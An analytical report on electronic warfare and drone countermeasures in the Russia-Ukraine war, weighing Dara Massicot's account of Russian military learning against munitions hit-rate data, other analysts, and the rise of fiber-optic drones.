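# Dara Massicot on Electronic Warfare and Drone Countermeasures in Ukraine

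## Massicot's work and how jamming affects drones and guided weapons

Electronic warfare is the use of radio energy to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment, and the protection of one's own. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have used it heavily against drones. They have also used it against guided munitions, which are shells, rockets and bombs that steer toward a chosen point, often using satellite signals. Dara Massicot, a specialist in the Russian armed forces, has followed Russia's electronic warfare since early in the war.

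Massicot is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. She came there from the RAND Corporation, where she was a senior policy researcher, and had also analyzed Russian military capabilities for the US Department of Defense (Carnegie Endowment, *Dara Massicot*). Her essay "What Russia Got Wrong", in the March/April 2023 issue of the journal Foreign Affairs (Council on Foreign Relations, *Foreign Affairs March/April 2023 Issue Launch*, 2023), deals mainly with Russia's failures in the first year of the war. In one, Russian forces trying to jam Ukrainian communications "also jammed their own" (quoted in The Week, *Why 'the Russian army just isn't very good'*). Her longer paper *Russian Military Reconstitution* (2024) examines how far Russia can rebuild its forces by 2030. It was funded by the Russia Strategic Initiative of US European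 Command, the American military headquarters for Europe. For this paper she used Russian news media, officials' statements, opposition outlets and military journals, added Ukrainian and Western material, and checked what she could against commercial satellite images. She warns that much of the information about the war is meant to influence, and that Russia has classified more and more defense topics. Her essay *How Russia Recovered* (Foreign Affairs, October 2025), on how the Russian military collects and spreads the lessons of combat, is the most directly relevant to electronic warfare.

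### Three signals and where they arrive

A drone may depend on three signals. The operator's transmitter sends commands to a receiver on the drone, and the drone sends video back to the operator's screen or goggles. These two signals form the control link. A separate receiver on the drone picks up satellite-navigation signals from GPS or Russia's GLONASS. Not every drone needs all three. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft usually flown into its target, steers by the video and can manage without a satellite position. A long-range attack drone on a preset route can fly without a pilot but must be able to determine its position.

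Jamming drowns out a signal with stronger noise at the receiver. The noise must reach the drone to block the operator's commands or satellite navigation, but it must reach the operator's antenna to block the video, and that antenna may be kilometers away behind a hill. A pilot who loses video can still control the drone but cannot see where it is going. If the commands are jammed instead, the video may stay clear while the drone flies off course. Satellite navigation signals are the weakest of the three because they travel about 20,000 kilometers, so a modest jammer with a clear line of sight to the drone can drown them out.

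In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret", whose unit runs electronic warfare for the 112th Territorial Defense Brigade, told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) that a drone's signal is like a song coming from a speaker. The crudest way to jam it is to bring a bigger speaker. If the listener can still make out the words of an Eminem track, for example, playing another rapper at the same speed works better. Interference that resembles the signal is harder for a receiver to filter out than plain noise.

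How a jammed drone responds depends on its programming. Some drones keep flying, and others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's unit exploits this retreat by jamming until the drone turns back, stopping until it comes forward again, and repeating this until the fuel runs out. Earlier in the war, Ukrainian crews were the ones having trouble with jamming. The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War* describes their jammed drones crashing, landing on the spot or, in the best case, flying home.

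Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A false satellite navigation signal gives the receiver a wrong position, so the autopilot steers toward the wrong place. Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank, told Panella and Epstein (2024), in *Russia's Jamming of American Weapons in Ukraine*, that jamming is easier than spoofing and needs cheaper equipment, so spoofing tends to serve narrower purposes such as hiding a location. Spoofing can also target the control link. For a time, Secret's unit imitated the Russian operator and sent the drone a command to reconnect. The drone dropped its real controller, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground.

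Transmitting also reveals the sender's position. The Kyiv Independent, drawing on RUSI's research, reported that Russia had placed roughly one large electronic-warfare system along every 10 kilometers of front. One type could take control of a drone and locate its operator to within a meter, for artillery to use. An operator who turns up the power to overcome jamming therefore becomes easier to find. Withington points out that a strong signal also makes a jammer easier to detect and destroy.

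### Power and distance

How much noise is too much depends on its strength relative to the wanted signal. In free space, with nothing in the way, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power. If the jammer and the operator have equal antennas and share the same band, the ratio at the drone's command receiver is:

jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power ÷ operator power) × (operator distance ÷ jammer distance)²

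If an operator with a 1-watt transmitter is 5 kilometers from a drone and a 10-watt jammer is 500 meters from it, the jammer has ten times the power and is ten times closer. Because received power falls with the square of distance, the jammer's signal at the drone is 1,000 times stronger than the operator's, a difference of 30 decibels (every 10 decibels is a factor of ten). If the distances were swapped, the operator's signal would be ten times stronger than the jammer's.

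The table shows the same drone flying in a straight line from its operator to a target 5.5 kilometers away, with the jammer beside the target.

| Distance from operator | Distance from jammer | Ratio | Decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 5 km | 0.1 | −10 |
| 1.3 km | 4.2 km | about 1 | about 0 |
| 2.75 km | 2.75 km | 10 | 10 |
| 5 km | 0.5 km | 1,000 | 30 |
| 5.4 km | 0.1 km | about 29,000 | about 45 |

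This is why a drone so often loses its link near the target. Defenders put jammers on the vehicles and positions they want to protect, so an attacking drone gets closer to the jammer as it moves away from its operator. Terrain makes this worse because, as the drone descends, trees, buildings and the ground come between it and the operator, while the jammer often has a clear line of sight to the drone.

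The table shows a trend but does not give a ratio at which links fail. Some links spread their signal or keep changing channel and survive a ratio well above 1, and a directional antenna can shut out part of the noise. In this simple geometry, jamming affects the video link far less than the command link, because the video receiver stays with the operator, 5.5 kilometers from the jammer. With a 1-watt video transmitter on the drone, the ratio at the operator's antenna rises from about 0.08 to about 8 while the ratio for commands rises from 0.1 to 1,000. Designers have tried to avoid jamming over the last few hundred meters by replacing the radio link with an optical fiber or by letting the drone steer itself at the end.

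### What jamming did to guided munitions

A satellite-guided shell has no operator link to jam, but it relies on the same weak satellite signal as a drone. The Washington Post described in May 2024 how Russian jammers transmit upward from the ground and cover a cone-shaped volume of air. Any guided munition that passes through the cone is at risk. A weapon that loses the signal can fall back on inertial guidance, if equipped with it, which uses sensors to track the weapon's own motion but accumulates error over time.

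The most quoted figure concerns Excalibur, an American 155-millimeter artillery shell with GPS guidance. Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them and only 6% did six weeks later. Patt, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, credits the numbers in a footnote to Jack Watling, a land-warfare scholar at RUSI. The time span is uncertain, because Defense One (2024) quotes Patt putting the same fall at "a matter of a few months". It also reports him saying that a Ukrainian radio lasts about three weeks before a countermeasure appears, while his written statement says three months. Patt used the numbers to illustrate his argument that the Pentagon updates its software too slowly.

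Better evidence comes from confidential assessments that Ukraine's military command prepared between fall 2023 and April 2024 and The Washington Post obtained. More than 50% of Excalibur shells hit their targets early in 2023. Over the next several months the share dropped below 10%, which the assessments attributed to GPS jamming. These rates are based on direct visual observation of where shells landed. The New York Times, which saw one of the reports, wrote that it covered nearly 3,000 shells that M777 howitzers fired from December 2022 through August 2023 on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts. Since both newspapers used the same reports, their stories count as one body of evidence.

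According to the study, the exact success rate is unclear because crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and many impacts went unobserved. Still, a fall from over half to under a tenth is hard to attribute to thin observation. The Kyiv Independent also describes a decline, reporting that the first shells arrived in March 2022, worked well for a year, and began missing in March 2023. That timeline is hard to reconcile with a collapse six weeks after first use, and the 70% and 6% figures are best read as rough endpoints.

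Jamming may not fully explain Excalibur's decline. The Washington Post reported that guided 155-millimeter shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and that nobody could say why. Artillery crews also had reason to give up on Excalibur because it needs time-consuming calculations and programming before each shot.

The public evidence is thinner for HIMARS, the truck-mounted American launcher that became known in 2022 for hitting ammunition depots and command points. The Ukrainian documents contain no assessment of its guided rockets, and the available testimony conflicts. One senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that by the war's second year Russian jamming had made HIMARS "completely ineffective". Yet according to the same report, Kyiv still considered the rockets effective, although jamming caused misses of 50 feet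 (about 15 meters) or more. A battalion commander described watching through a reconnaissance drone near Bakhmut as every rocket in a strike missed. In January 2024 the Ukrainian command asked its supporters for old M26 cluster rockets as an alternative, since these scatter bomblets over a wide area and have no guidance to jam. The request suggests that it did not fully trust its guided rockets. The effect of a 15-meter error depends on the target, since a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge would land in the water, while one aimed at a large ammunition dump may still set it on fire.

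Aircraft bombs show that the decline could be reversed, at least for a while. Ukraine began using JDAMs, bombs with an American satellite-guidance kit, in February 2023. Within weeks they were missing by 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile. Leaked Pentagon documents from that spring, which RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses, showed that American officials were worried too. Improved kits arrived in May, Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and hit rates reached their low in July. Even so, the Ukrainian assessment put the rate above 60% for much of the year. Nearly 90% of the smaller GBU-39 bombs hit their targets. A ground-launched version proved ineffective. The Pentagon's acquisition chief, apparently speaking of this weapon, cited jamming along with tactical and logistical problems.

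These rates date from between late 2022 and April 2024, and both sides have had time to change the weapons since. The United States stopped supplying Excalibur around the end of 2023. By May 2024 it was fitting HIMARS with extra equipment to keep its positioning accurate, and the US Air Force had announced a contract for JDAM seekers that lock onto jammers. Ukrainian crews learned to hit known jammers with drones before firing HIMARS, which worked in some cases. Jamming had affected Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile less from the start because the missile also compares the terrain below with a stored map. Ukrainian officials nonetheless told The Washington Post that they expected the weapons still working in 2024 to become much less effective within a year.

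### Massicot's claim about Ukrainian strikes

Massicot writes in *How Russia Recovered* that in 2022 and 2023 Ukraine could hit Russian command centers, stockpiles and supply lines with relative ease. She says that Russian electronic countermeasures and adjusted missile defenses had made such attacks more difficult by 2025, when she was writing. She names no weapons and gives no hit rates or strike counts, so her claim is an expert's judgment of the general trend.

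The munitions record shows that Russian jamming did make GPS-guided weapons less accurate, including, according to Ukrainian officials, the rockets that had badly damaged depots and command posts. The dates fit Massicot's account less well, because Excalibur's hit rate collapsed and JDAM had its worst months in 2023, during the period she calls relatively easy. Either that period ended sooner than she suggests, or the accuracy of these particular weapons did not decide how strikes on the Russian rear went. The second explanation has some support. Excalibur reaches only about 15 to 24 miles, and Ukrainian gunners used it against artillery and armored vehicles, so its hit rate is poor evidence about strikes on headquarters and supply dumps farther back.

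The munitions data contain almost nothing about missile defenses. Ukrainian officials acknowledged that Russia had shot down some Storm Shadows and could engage the longer-range ATACMS missiles, but they gave no rates. It is impossible to tell from this how much of the added difficulty came from jamming and how much from interception.

Another cause is unrelated to guidance. After the first HIMARS strikes, Russia moved its depots and command posts out of the launcher's range, Axios' *Putin's war* (2023) reported. Having fewer good targets within reach would make strikes harder even if every shell and rocket were accurate. Massicot notes in the 2025 essay that Moscow changed its logistics to make them more survivable, though she does not list this among the reasons in her passage on Ukrainian strikes. In the 2023 Axios article, Massicot, then at RAND, was already describing Russian efforts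 to make electronic warfare "pretty lethal" against Ukrainian drones and reconnaissance.

Ukrainian strikes could still succeed despite Russian jamming. Withington told The New York Times that Ukrainian forces had concentrated on knocking out fixed Russian radars and jammers, particularly in Crimea, and had then been able to hit command posts and supply depots deep behind the lines.

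## How Russia repaired its electronic warfare forces, in Massicot's account

Massicot reports in *How Russia Recovered* that malfunctions caused 60 to 70% of Russia's electronic warfare failures from 2022 to 2024, and that Ukrainian fire caused the other 30 to 40%. She takes these figures from Military Thought, the Russian armed forces' flagship journal, but names neither the article nor its author. She also reports that the Russians found defects in 30% of the hundreds of systems they checked in a snap inspection. The most common fault was poor electronic components, particularly circuits. She gives no source or date for the inspection.

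The 30% is the share of systems that had something wrong with them, though some may still have worked. The 60 to 70% is the share of failures caused by malfunction, and it does not measure how often systems failed. Suppose 20 jammers fail in a year, 13 through malfunction and seven through Ukrainian fire. Malfunction then accounts for 65% of the failures. If Ukrainian fire had disabled 13 jammers instead of seven, that share would have been 50%, even though the Russian equipment was no more reliable.

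Massicot places the worst equipment problems in the first year of the invasion. The Military Thought figures run through 2024, well after the repairs she describes had begun, but they combine three years and so cannot show whether breakdowns became rarer.

Michael Kofman, Massicot's colleague at Carnegie, instead blames the early failures on the way Russia invaded. His *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023* (2024) draws on six trips to Ukraine and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Units raced ahead to seize road junctions and surround cities, and nobody coordinated the jammers with nearby signals troops, air defenses and aircraft. Many units had fallen back on unencrypted radios, which Russian jamming then disrupted. Pilots had trouble with interference from the jamming pods on their own wingtips. Massicot mentioned this self-jamming in her 2023 essay, but in 2025 she emphasizes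 faulty equipment. The difference matters because better circuits would not stop a jammer from blocking a neighboring battalion's radios.

### From the front line to the combat manual

Russian soldiers improvised from the first weeks of the war and swapped advice through social media and self-published manuals. Massicot argues that such lessons often disappear unless the wider organization collects them. According to her, the militaries that learn best acquire combat experience, analyze it, recommend changes, share the lessons and then implement them. She says Russia had built a system for doing this by early 2023.

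In 2022, the military ordered staff officers and researchers to frontline command posts to gain experience. They reviewed the results of battles, combed through commanders' logs and interviewed personnel. The logs were not enough because Russian units do not write everything down, particularly bad news, Massicot said in *The Future of Russian Power* (2026), a Carnegie panel discussion with Hoffman, Rumer and colleagues. Defense companies also sent specialists into occupied Ukraine to fix equipment, study how it performed and report back, as they had done in Syria.

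The researchers' reports went to the wartime headquarters in Rostov, the General Staff in Moscow, the service headquarters, the military academies, defense firms and research institutes. At the 2026 panel, Massicot said electronic warfare is one of the fields in which Russian organizations take a problem from the front, develop a solution, test it and pass it back to the force. More than 20 commissions in Moscow are supposed to ensure that the resulting recommendations take effect.

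Bulletins, workshops and conferences spread the lessons. In the example closest to electronic warfare, the Southern Military District has repeatedly brought together soldiers and commanders from the air force, ground forces and electronic warfare troops, along with people from industry, to learn how to detect, suppress and destroy drones. These meetings address the problem Kofman describes as well as the one Massicot describes, since the people who jam meet the people whose equipment they might jam by mistake.

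Russia made over 450 interim changes to its combat manuals in three years, and its military leaders expect to rewrite the manuals completely after the war. The Ministry of Defense relaxed its rules to shorten research and development. Manufacturers fitted some vehicles with improved jammers. Massicot says the defense sector is addressing manufacturing defects and improving maintenance procedures for electronic warfare systems.

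Massicot gives no later defect rate to compare with the 30%. The commissions and manual changes cover the whole military, and she does not say how many of them concern electronic warfare. Her essay is good evidence that Russia organized a repair effort, but it does not measure how much the equipment improved.

### What changed at the front

Kofman offers more direct evidence that Russian jamming improved. Before the war, Russian systems were mostly modernized versions of late Soviet equipment on large vehicles. One of them, the Zhitel, could disrupt satellite navigation and communications up to 30 kilometers away, but it was easy to spot. Russia lost at least 20 systems of this family in 2022 and 2023. Crews began to set up antennas away from their vehicles, so that a strike on the antenna would spare the rest, and the army moved toward smaller, cheaper jammers. By 2023 it had arranged them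 in layers:

| Distance from the front line | Russian defenses against drones |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | Observation posts with detectors and anti-drone guns; small jammers in the trenches |
| 1–3 km | Stationary jamming posts run by battalions |
| 3–5 km | Mobile posts along the main drone routes, with detectors, jammers and firearms |

A trench jammer cost less than $2,000 and covered a few dozen to a few hundred meters. The short range was partly an advantage, because soldiers could switch the device on without disrupting everyone else. By late 2023, Russian operators had become good at detecting an incoming FPV drone's frequency and retuning their jammers to it. They also learned to pause jamming so that their own attack helicopters or Lancet attack drones could pass. Kofman concludes that a fair part of the improvement came from experience and better coordination rather than new technology.

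Results still varied by location. In the open country of Zaporizhzhia, vehicles with a jammer called Kupol-PRO suffered fewer FPV strikes. Near the Kreminna forest in Luhansk, Ukrainian drones repeatedly hit vehicles with such protection. Trench jammers also drained their batteries, and crews could not leave larger systems on for long without giving away their position.

### Where the system fails

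Massicot thinks the Russian military is good at acquiring, analyzing and disseminating experience but bad at implementing the resulting recommendations. For example, officials had recommended overhauling the country's quality control system because of the many breakdowns, but the overhaul had not happened by October 2025. A company specialist can replace a jammer's bad circuit at the front, but without better inspection at the factory, the next jammer may arrive with the same fault.

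Training has similar gaps. Volunteers bound for Ukraine now practice for a battlefield full of drones, but their courses are too short. Russian officials report that some district training centers teach outdated material, and the military has resorted to snap inspections to make sure instructors adopt new directives. Outdated teaching is a particular handicap in electronic warfare because operators need to know which frequencies Ukrainian drones are using now.

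Massicot says Russia is still struggling to learn any lessons about discipline and professionalism. Some commanders are abusive or absent. Neighboring units fail to coordinate, and soldiers die as a result when troops rotate or maneuver. Poor coordination between neighboring units also led Russian forces to jam one another in 2022, though she does not connect the current failures to jamming.

Four months later, in RFE/RL's *Four Years Of The Ukraine Invasion* (2026), she was just as cautious. She said that Russian forces were adapting to battlefield conditions and that more permanent changes in strategy and operations would come after the war. She hesitated to call those future changes "reform" because reform requires an army to acknowledge its problems, and she saw no willingness to acknowledge the "rampant and horrific discipline problems" at the front. In the same article, Nick Reynolds,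 a land-warfare researcher at RUSI, called what Russia had done adaptation because immediate pressures drove most of it. In his view, Russia was building a force good enough for its current problems rather than the ideal one for a future war. Juha Kukkola of the Finnish National Defense University doubted that the lessons would transfer to another war at all.

Massicot said at the April 2026 panel that the Russian military is adapting in two ways at once: quick battlefield adaptation, which helps troops survive, and what she calls deep learning, which takes years and changes doctrine, structure and the size of the force. Russian planners are already discussing those deeper changes, she said, but have put off finishing the work until the fighting ends. As a precedent, she cited the Red Army, which spent about seven years after 1945 absorbing the lessons of the Second World War.

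### Rival accounts of Russian learning

In his study, Kofman gives headquarters a smaller role than Massicot does. He writes that despite Russia's reputation for central direction, the evolution of its drones and electronic warfare "appeared to be more organic". His Ukrainian contacts described the electronic warfare landscape as a "jungle" in which new systems and tactics emerged quickly. He credits the state with mass production and, citing RUSI, notes that most Russian platoons received some kind of portable jammer. The two accounts are compatible if units worked out many of the methods and the state supplied the equipment. Neither author traces a jamming tactic from a frontline report through a commission and into a manual, which would show how much the official system contributed.

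In *Russia's Adaptation Advantage*, written after two years of war, the retired Australian general Mick Ryan argues that Ukraine is better at tactical adaptation because its units experiment freely, though it can struggle to spread what they learn. Russia learns slowly from its lower ranks because officers are reluctant to report failure, but it can apply what it does learn across the army and the defense industry. Ryan calls this strategic adaptation and considers it more important for winning wars. Massicot agrees that Russia can spread lessons, but she disagrees about the result, because her evidence indicates that many lessons reach the units and are never put into practice.

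Fabrizio Minniti and Giangiuseppe Pili seem to say the opposite of Ryan. In RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* (2026), they describe a military that adapts rapidly in tactics and technology but very slowly in organization. The disagreement is partly about words, since Ryan's strategic adaptation is largely a matter of how a state uses its resources, while Minniti and Pili are writing about command. They argue that the Kremlin treats initiative among junior officers as a potential threat, so it keeps decisions centralized even when that slows the army down. They list uneven coordination of electronic warfare with land, air and cyber operations among the results. But Massicot reports that Russian instructors now teach some junior officers to work out for themselves how to reach an objective, which she calls a major shift. It is unclear how many officers receive this training or are allowed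 to use it.

The Egmont Institute's *Beyond Lessons Learned* (2026) comes closest to combining these views. It shares Massicot's premise that the learning system matters more than any one weapon. But it describes a hybrid system in which volunteers, veterans, private developers and military bloggers work alongside the ministry's researchers and shorten the time it takes to turn combat experience into changes. This is compatible with Kofman's organic evolution. According to the paper, the system fails at the political level, where Russia cannot correct its own strategy.

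Massicot places the main failure between the headquarters and the unit, while the RUSI and Egmont papers place it at the top. This leads to different expectations for the postwar army. If the problem is implementation, then time, money and determined leadership could do a lot to fix it, and Massicot points out that the collapse in funding and leadership support that ruined reform in the 1990s is absent today. But if the army is rigid because the regime needs it to be, it will stay rigid after the war. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military Forecasting the Threat* takes a middle position and expects institutional dishonesty to hinder Russian learning but not prevent it. The faulty jammers suggest that both views are partly right, because Russia identified the defects but did not overhaul the inspection system that had let them through.

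### Her forecast and the fighting of 2026

In October 2025, Massicot judged that Ukraine's advantage in innovation was eroding. She expected Russia to go on trading soldiers' lives for slow gains in the Donbas, probably without a dramatic breakthrough.

Russia had made no breakthrough by the middle of 2026, and its gains were much slower than before. *Why a Weaker Russia Keeps Fighting* puts them at more than 1,600 square miles in 2025 and at most about 250 in the first half of 2026, less than a third of the earlier pace. Figures from DeepState, a Ukrainian monitoring group, show the same slowdown. Russia took slightly more than 4,000 square kilometers in the war's fourth year, which ended in February 2026, or about 330 a month, according to The Insider's *Record losses and minimal gains*. In April it took 141, the Kyiv Independent reported.

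Russia lost ground in some places. Whisler and Kofman (2026) report in *A Return to Mass* that Ukrainian counterattacks regained territory around Kupyansk and in Zaporizhzhia. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn report in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* that Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days of February 2026. "Slow gains" fairly describes Russia's progress in 2025 but overstates it for the months that followed.

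Territorial gains are a poor measure of innovation, however. Whisler and Kofman attribute Russia's limited advances to manpower as well as technology. In 2025 Russia recruited about 35,000 soldiers a month and lost a similar number killed or seriously wounded, and by early 2026 its losses had exceeded recruitment for several months. Drones, mines and artillery also forced its infantry to advance one or two at a time, too few to exploit a gap in the Ukrainian line.

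Ukraine's mid-range strikes are a better test of her claim about innovation. Horowitz and his coauthors report that in 2026 Ukrainian drones were hitting targets 30 to 100 kilometers behind the front, including electronic warfare and radar sites. Repairing a jammer helps Russia little if Ukraine can find and hit it. Massicot also wrote that Russian countermeasures had made attacks on the rear more difficult. That may have been true at the time, but these strikes show it was out of date by the following spring.

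Russia also carries out such attacks. Minniti and Pili describe Russian strikes since late 2024 on roads, railways and bridges up to 100 kilometers behind the Ukrainian front. The Atlantic Council calls Ukraine's advantage a temporary window and sees early signs that Russia is adapting. At the Carnegie panel, Kofman described a three-to-four-month cycle in which one side fields something that works and the other begins to counter or copy it. The record of 2025 and 2026 looks more like a lead that changes hands than a steady erosion of Ukraine's advantage. That pattern does not fit well with Ryan's expectation that Russia would keep improving as the war went on, at least if improvement means results on the battlefield.

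In April 2026 Massicot said that Russia still had no solution to its biggest problem, its inability to mass troops under constant drone surveillance. In July she discussed the war's changed momentum on a podcast, *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot* (Kofman, Massicot and Evans, 2026). She came closest to revising her account in August, in a question-and-answer piece, *Is the Russia-Ukraine War Vibe Shift Real?* (Massicot, Miller and Weiss, 2026). According to its summary, the shift in Kyiv's favor may be important, but "it only goes so far."

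## Fiber-optic control and its limits

While Russia was repairing its jammers, its engineers were also building fiber-optic drones, which Ukrainian jammers could not stop. At the April 2026 Carnegie panel with Hoffman and colleagues, Kofman said Russia had led in this area. Massicot appears not to have commented publicly on fiber-optic control, so the evidence here comes from soldiers, reporters and other analysts.

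### How the link works

A fiber-optic drone is usually an FPV drone with a cylinder hanging between its frame and its munition. The cylinder holds a spool of glass fiber thinner than fishing line, and the other end of the fiber connects to the operator's controls. As the drone flies, the fiber unwinds and settles on the ground behind it. Pulses of light carry commands to the drone and video back. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* compares the design to the TOW, a Cold War-era American anti-tank missile that trails a wire.

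Even a powerful jammer cannot disrupt a fiber-optic link, because the link has no antenna to pick up noise and radio waves do not disturb light inside glass. The drone is also immune to jammers on the pilot's own side, which often bring down radio-controlled FPV drones. Hills and walls interfere less with the connection, and pilots can fly into hangars, bunkers and tunnels. Since the drone transmits nothing, radio detectors cannot detect it or help anyone locate the pilot. Noah Sylvia of RUSI explained in Euronews' *Ukraine war* (2024) that experts could recognize the Russian fiber-optic drones from their footage, which stayed sharp where radio video would have broken up.

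The spool is heavy and bulky, so the drone needs a larger frame, stronger motors and a bigger battery. This makes it slower, less agile and easier to shoot down than a standard FPV drone. In *Fiber Optic Drones*, a paper for the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, Braszko (2025) adds that a long trailing line acts like a sail and makes the drone harder to control. The drone can also cut the line with its own propeller or break it by circling an object.

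Accounts differ on whether the fiber snags. Braszko writes that fast drones unspool it without tangling, even in forests. Roche (2026) describes in *A Revolution in Drone Warfare* how a Ukrainian company tested a new model in the woods near Kyiv and the fiber caught in bushes, weeds and the engineer's hair. Both accounts can be right, because the drone pulls fresh fiber off its spool as it flies, so a snag far behind it does no harm unless the fiber snaps. The danger comes when the drone doubles back and pulls against fiber that has already caught.

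### Range against payload

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) cites a reported range of 30 kilometers and a load of seven kilograms for one Russian model, the Veterok. Ordinary telecommunications fiber, a quarter of a millimeter thick with its coating, weighs roughly 65 grams per kilometer, so 30 kilometers weighs about two kilograms without the reel. It is unclear from these figures whether the seven kilograms includes the spool. If it does, about five kilograms remain for the warhead. A 10-kilometer spool would leave more than six, and a 50-kilometer spool less than four. Longer flights also need more battery, which further reduces the weight available for the warhead.

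A drone's reach beyond the front is also shorter than its fiber. With a 30-kilometer spool, a crew that launches from 10 kilometers behind its own line can reach at most 20 kilometers past it, and any detour uses up fiber.

Spool lengths have still increased quickly. In spring 2025, Oleksandr, call sign "Skhid", who commands a drone team in Ukraine's Achilles regiment, told the Kyiv Independent that most of his spools were 10 kilometers long and that 20-kilometer spools were still in testing. By April 2026, an expert in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) was describing cables up to 50 kilometers long.

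Some ranges were announced before they were common in practice. In September 2025, Russian military bloggers said the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made partly of plywood and foam, could fly 20 or even 40 kilometers on fiber-optic cable. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", replied that the cable would reduce both its warhead and its range. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he called those flights first attempts that had not caught on, and that Russia was only then increasing the drones' use in several areas, with a range of up to 30 kilometers.

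### Kursk and the race to catch up

The Kyiv Independent traces the idea to 2023, when Russian commentators and military bloggers were demanding a Russian breakthrough instead of copies of Ukrainian drones. Both sides were trying to beat jamming with software that steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight. That software was often less reliable than a good pilot and required more expensive hardware on each drone, so some Russian engineers turned to fiber. The first model to reach the front in numbers, the Knyaz Vandal Novgorodsky, came from Ushkuynik, a technology project that the political scientist Aleksey Chadaev had founded as a volunteer. This origin fits Kofman's description of Russian innovation as "organic" better than it fits the idea of a learning system run from headquarters.

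After Ukraine's incursion into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, its troops there depended on a single supply route from Sumy to the Russian town of Sudzha, which made an ideal target for fiber-optic drones. Russian crews hunted vehicles along the route for seven months. Sutea (2026) reports in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* that Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, a ratio he calls unprecedented. A medic who was in Sudzha at the time told the Kyiv Independent that "our logistics just collapsed". Ukraine withdrew in March 2025.

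Other weapons also contributed to the losses, however. A Ukrainian mortar commander in CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields* described losing equipment under constant glide bombing and attacks by large numbers of FPV drones, many but not all of them controlled by fiber. Sutea's vehicle count covers losses from every cause. He also finds that a disproportionate share of published videos of Russian fiber-optic strikes came from Kursk, but Russian bloggers chose which videos to publish. The drones probably mattered mainly because there was only one road to watch.

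Russian units then took the method to Donetsk. Near Toretsk, one Ukrainian brigade ran out of medical evacuation vehicles within a month. In April 2025 fiber-optic drones began reaching Kostiantynivka, a supply hub just over 10 kilometers from the front.

Ukraine was slower to start using fiber-optic drones. In March 2025 Kyrylo Veres, commander of the K-2 drone regiment, estimated that about one in 10 Ukrainian drone units was using fiber effectively. Production then rose fast. By February 2026, Sutea writes, Ukraine had approved more than 80 domestic fiber-optic systems, and the Birds of Magyar unit was flying one with a range of about 40 kilometers. Sutea now considers Ukraine ahead in some respects.

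### What Rubikon added

In *How Russia Recovered*, Massicot briefly describes Rubikon as Russia's elite drone research and operations unit and says that its experiments with tactics now inform how other drone units are trained. She does not discuss its role in Kursk or its effect on Ukrainian supply.

Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* credits Rubikon with leading the counterattack in Kursk in spring 2025, when its fiber-optic drones damaged or destroyed hundreds of trucks and other vehicles within weeks. ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes the next stage, around Pokrovsk and Hulyaipole, where Russian forces used fiber-optic drones, glide bombs and Gerans to close highways and forest tracks to vehicles. When Ukrainians began carrying supplies with heavy drones and ground robots instead, Rubikon's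 crews attacked those too. ISW judges that this campaign probably made the Russian advances in both areas possible.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, qualifies that claim. According to FPRI's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026), Russia's Center Group of Forces divided the ground more than 10 kilometers beyond the front into 22 sectors in the summer of 2025 and gave 14 of them to Rubikon detachments. Even with elite units concentrated there, Russian forces did not break through that fall. The two accounts are compatible, since cutting supply can win ground slowly without breaking a front.

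Some of Rubikon's later successes also came from drones without fiber-optic control. In January 2026 it published footage of strikes on and near the highway from Pokrovsk to Pavlohrad, 26 to more than 70 kilometers behind the front. ISW attributes these strikes mainly to drones with Starlink satellite terminals, which SpaceX blocked for Russian users on February 1.

FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) lends some support to what Massicot says about teaching, listing training among Rubikon's official duties, alongside research, procurement and combat. But Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army, rather than Rubikon, developed the sector system in response to a Ukrainian program, and other Russian armies then tried their own versions. Rubikon is therefore one of several sources of new methods. It also grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to roughly 5,000 in 2026, which FPRI says lowered the quality of its recruits.

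### How many drones use fiber

The highest published share comes from Tatarigami, the pseudonymous founder of the Ukrainian analysis group Frontelligence Insight. The available estimates cover different places and measure different things.

| Date | Area | Basis | Fiber-optic share of Russian FPV drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 2nd Combined Arms Army, 5–10 km beyond the front | Daily allocation reported by FPRI | 20% (111 of 560) |
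| September 2025 | Kharkiv direction | Ukrainian brigade, cited by ISW | A minority |
| 2026 | "Certain key sectors" | Tatarigami, cited by Euromaidan Press | 60% |

The share has probably risen, but these figures cannot show by how much. The first is a planned supply, and the last covers sectors where Russia concentrates its best equipment. The Kharkiv brigade said Russia still relied largely on radio there because it lacked trained pilots. Euromaidan Press nevertheless writes that most Russian FPV drones now use fiber, a much broader claim than Tatarigami's.

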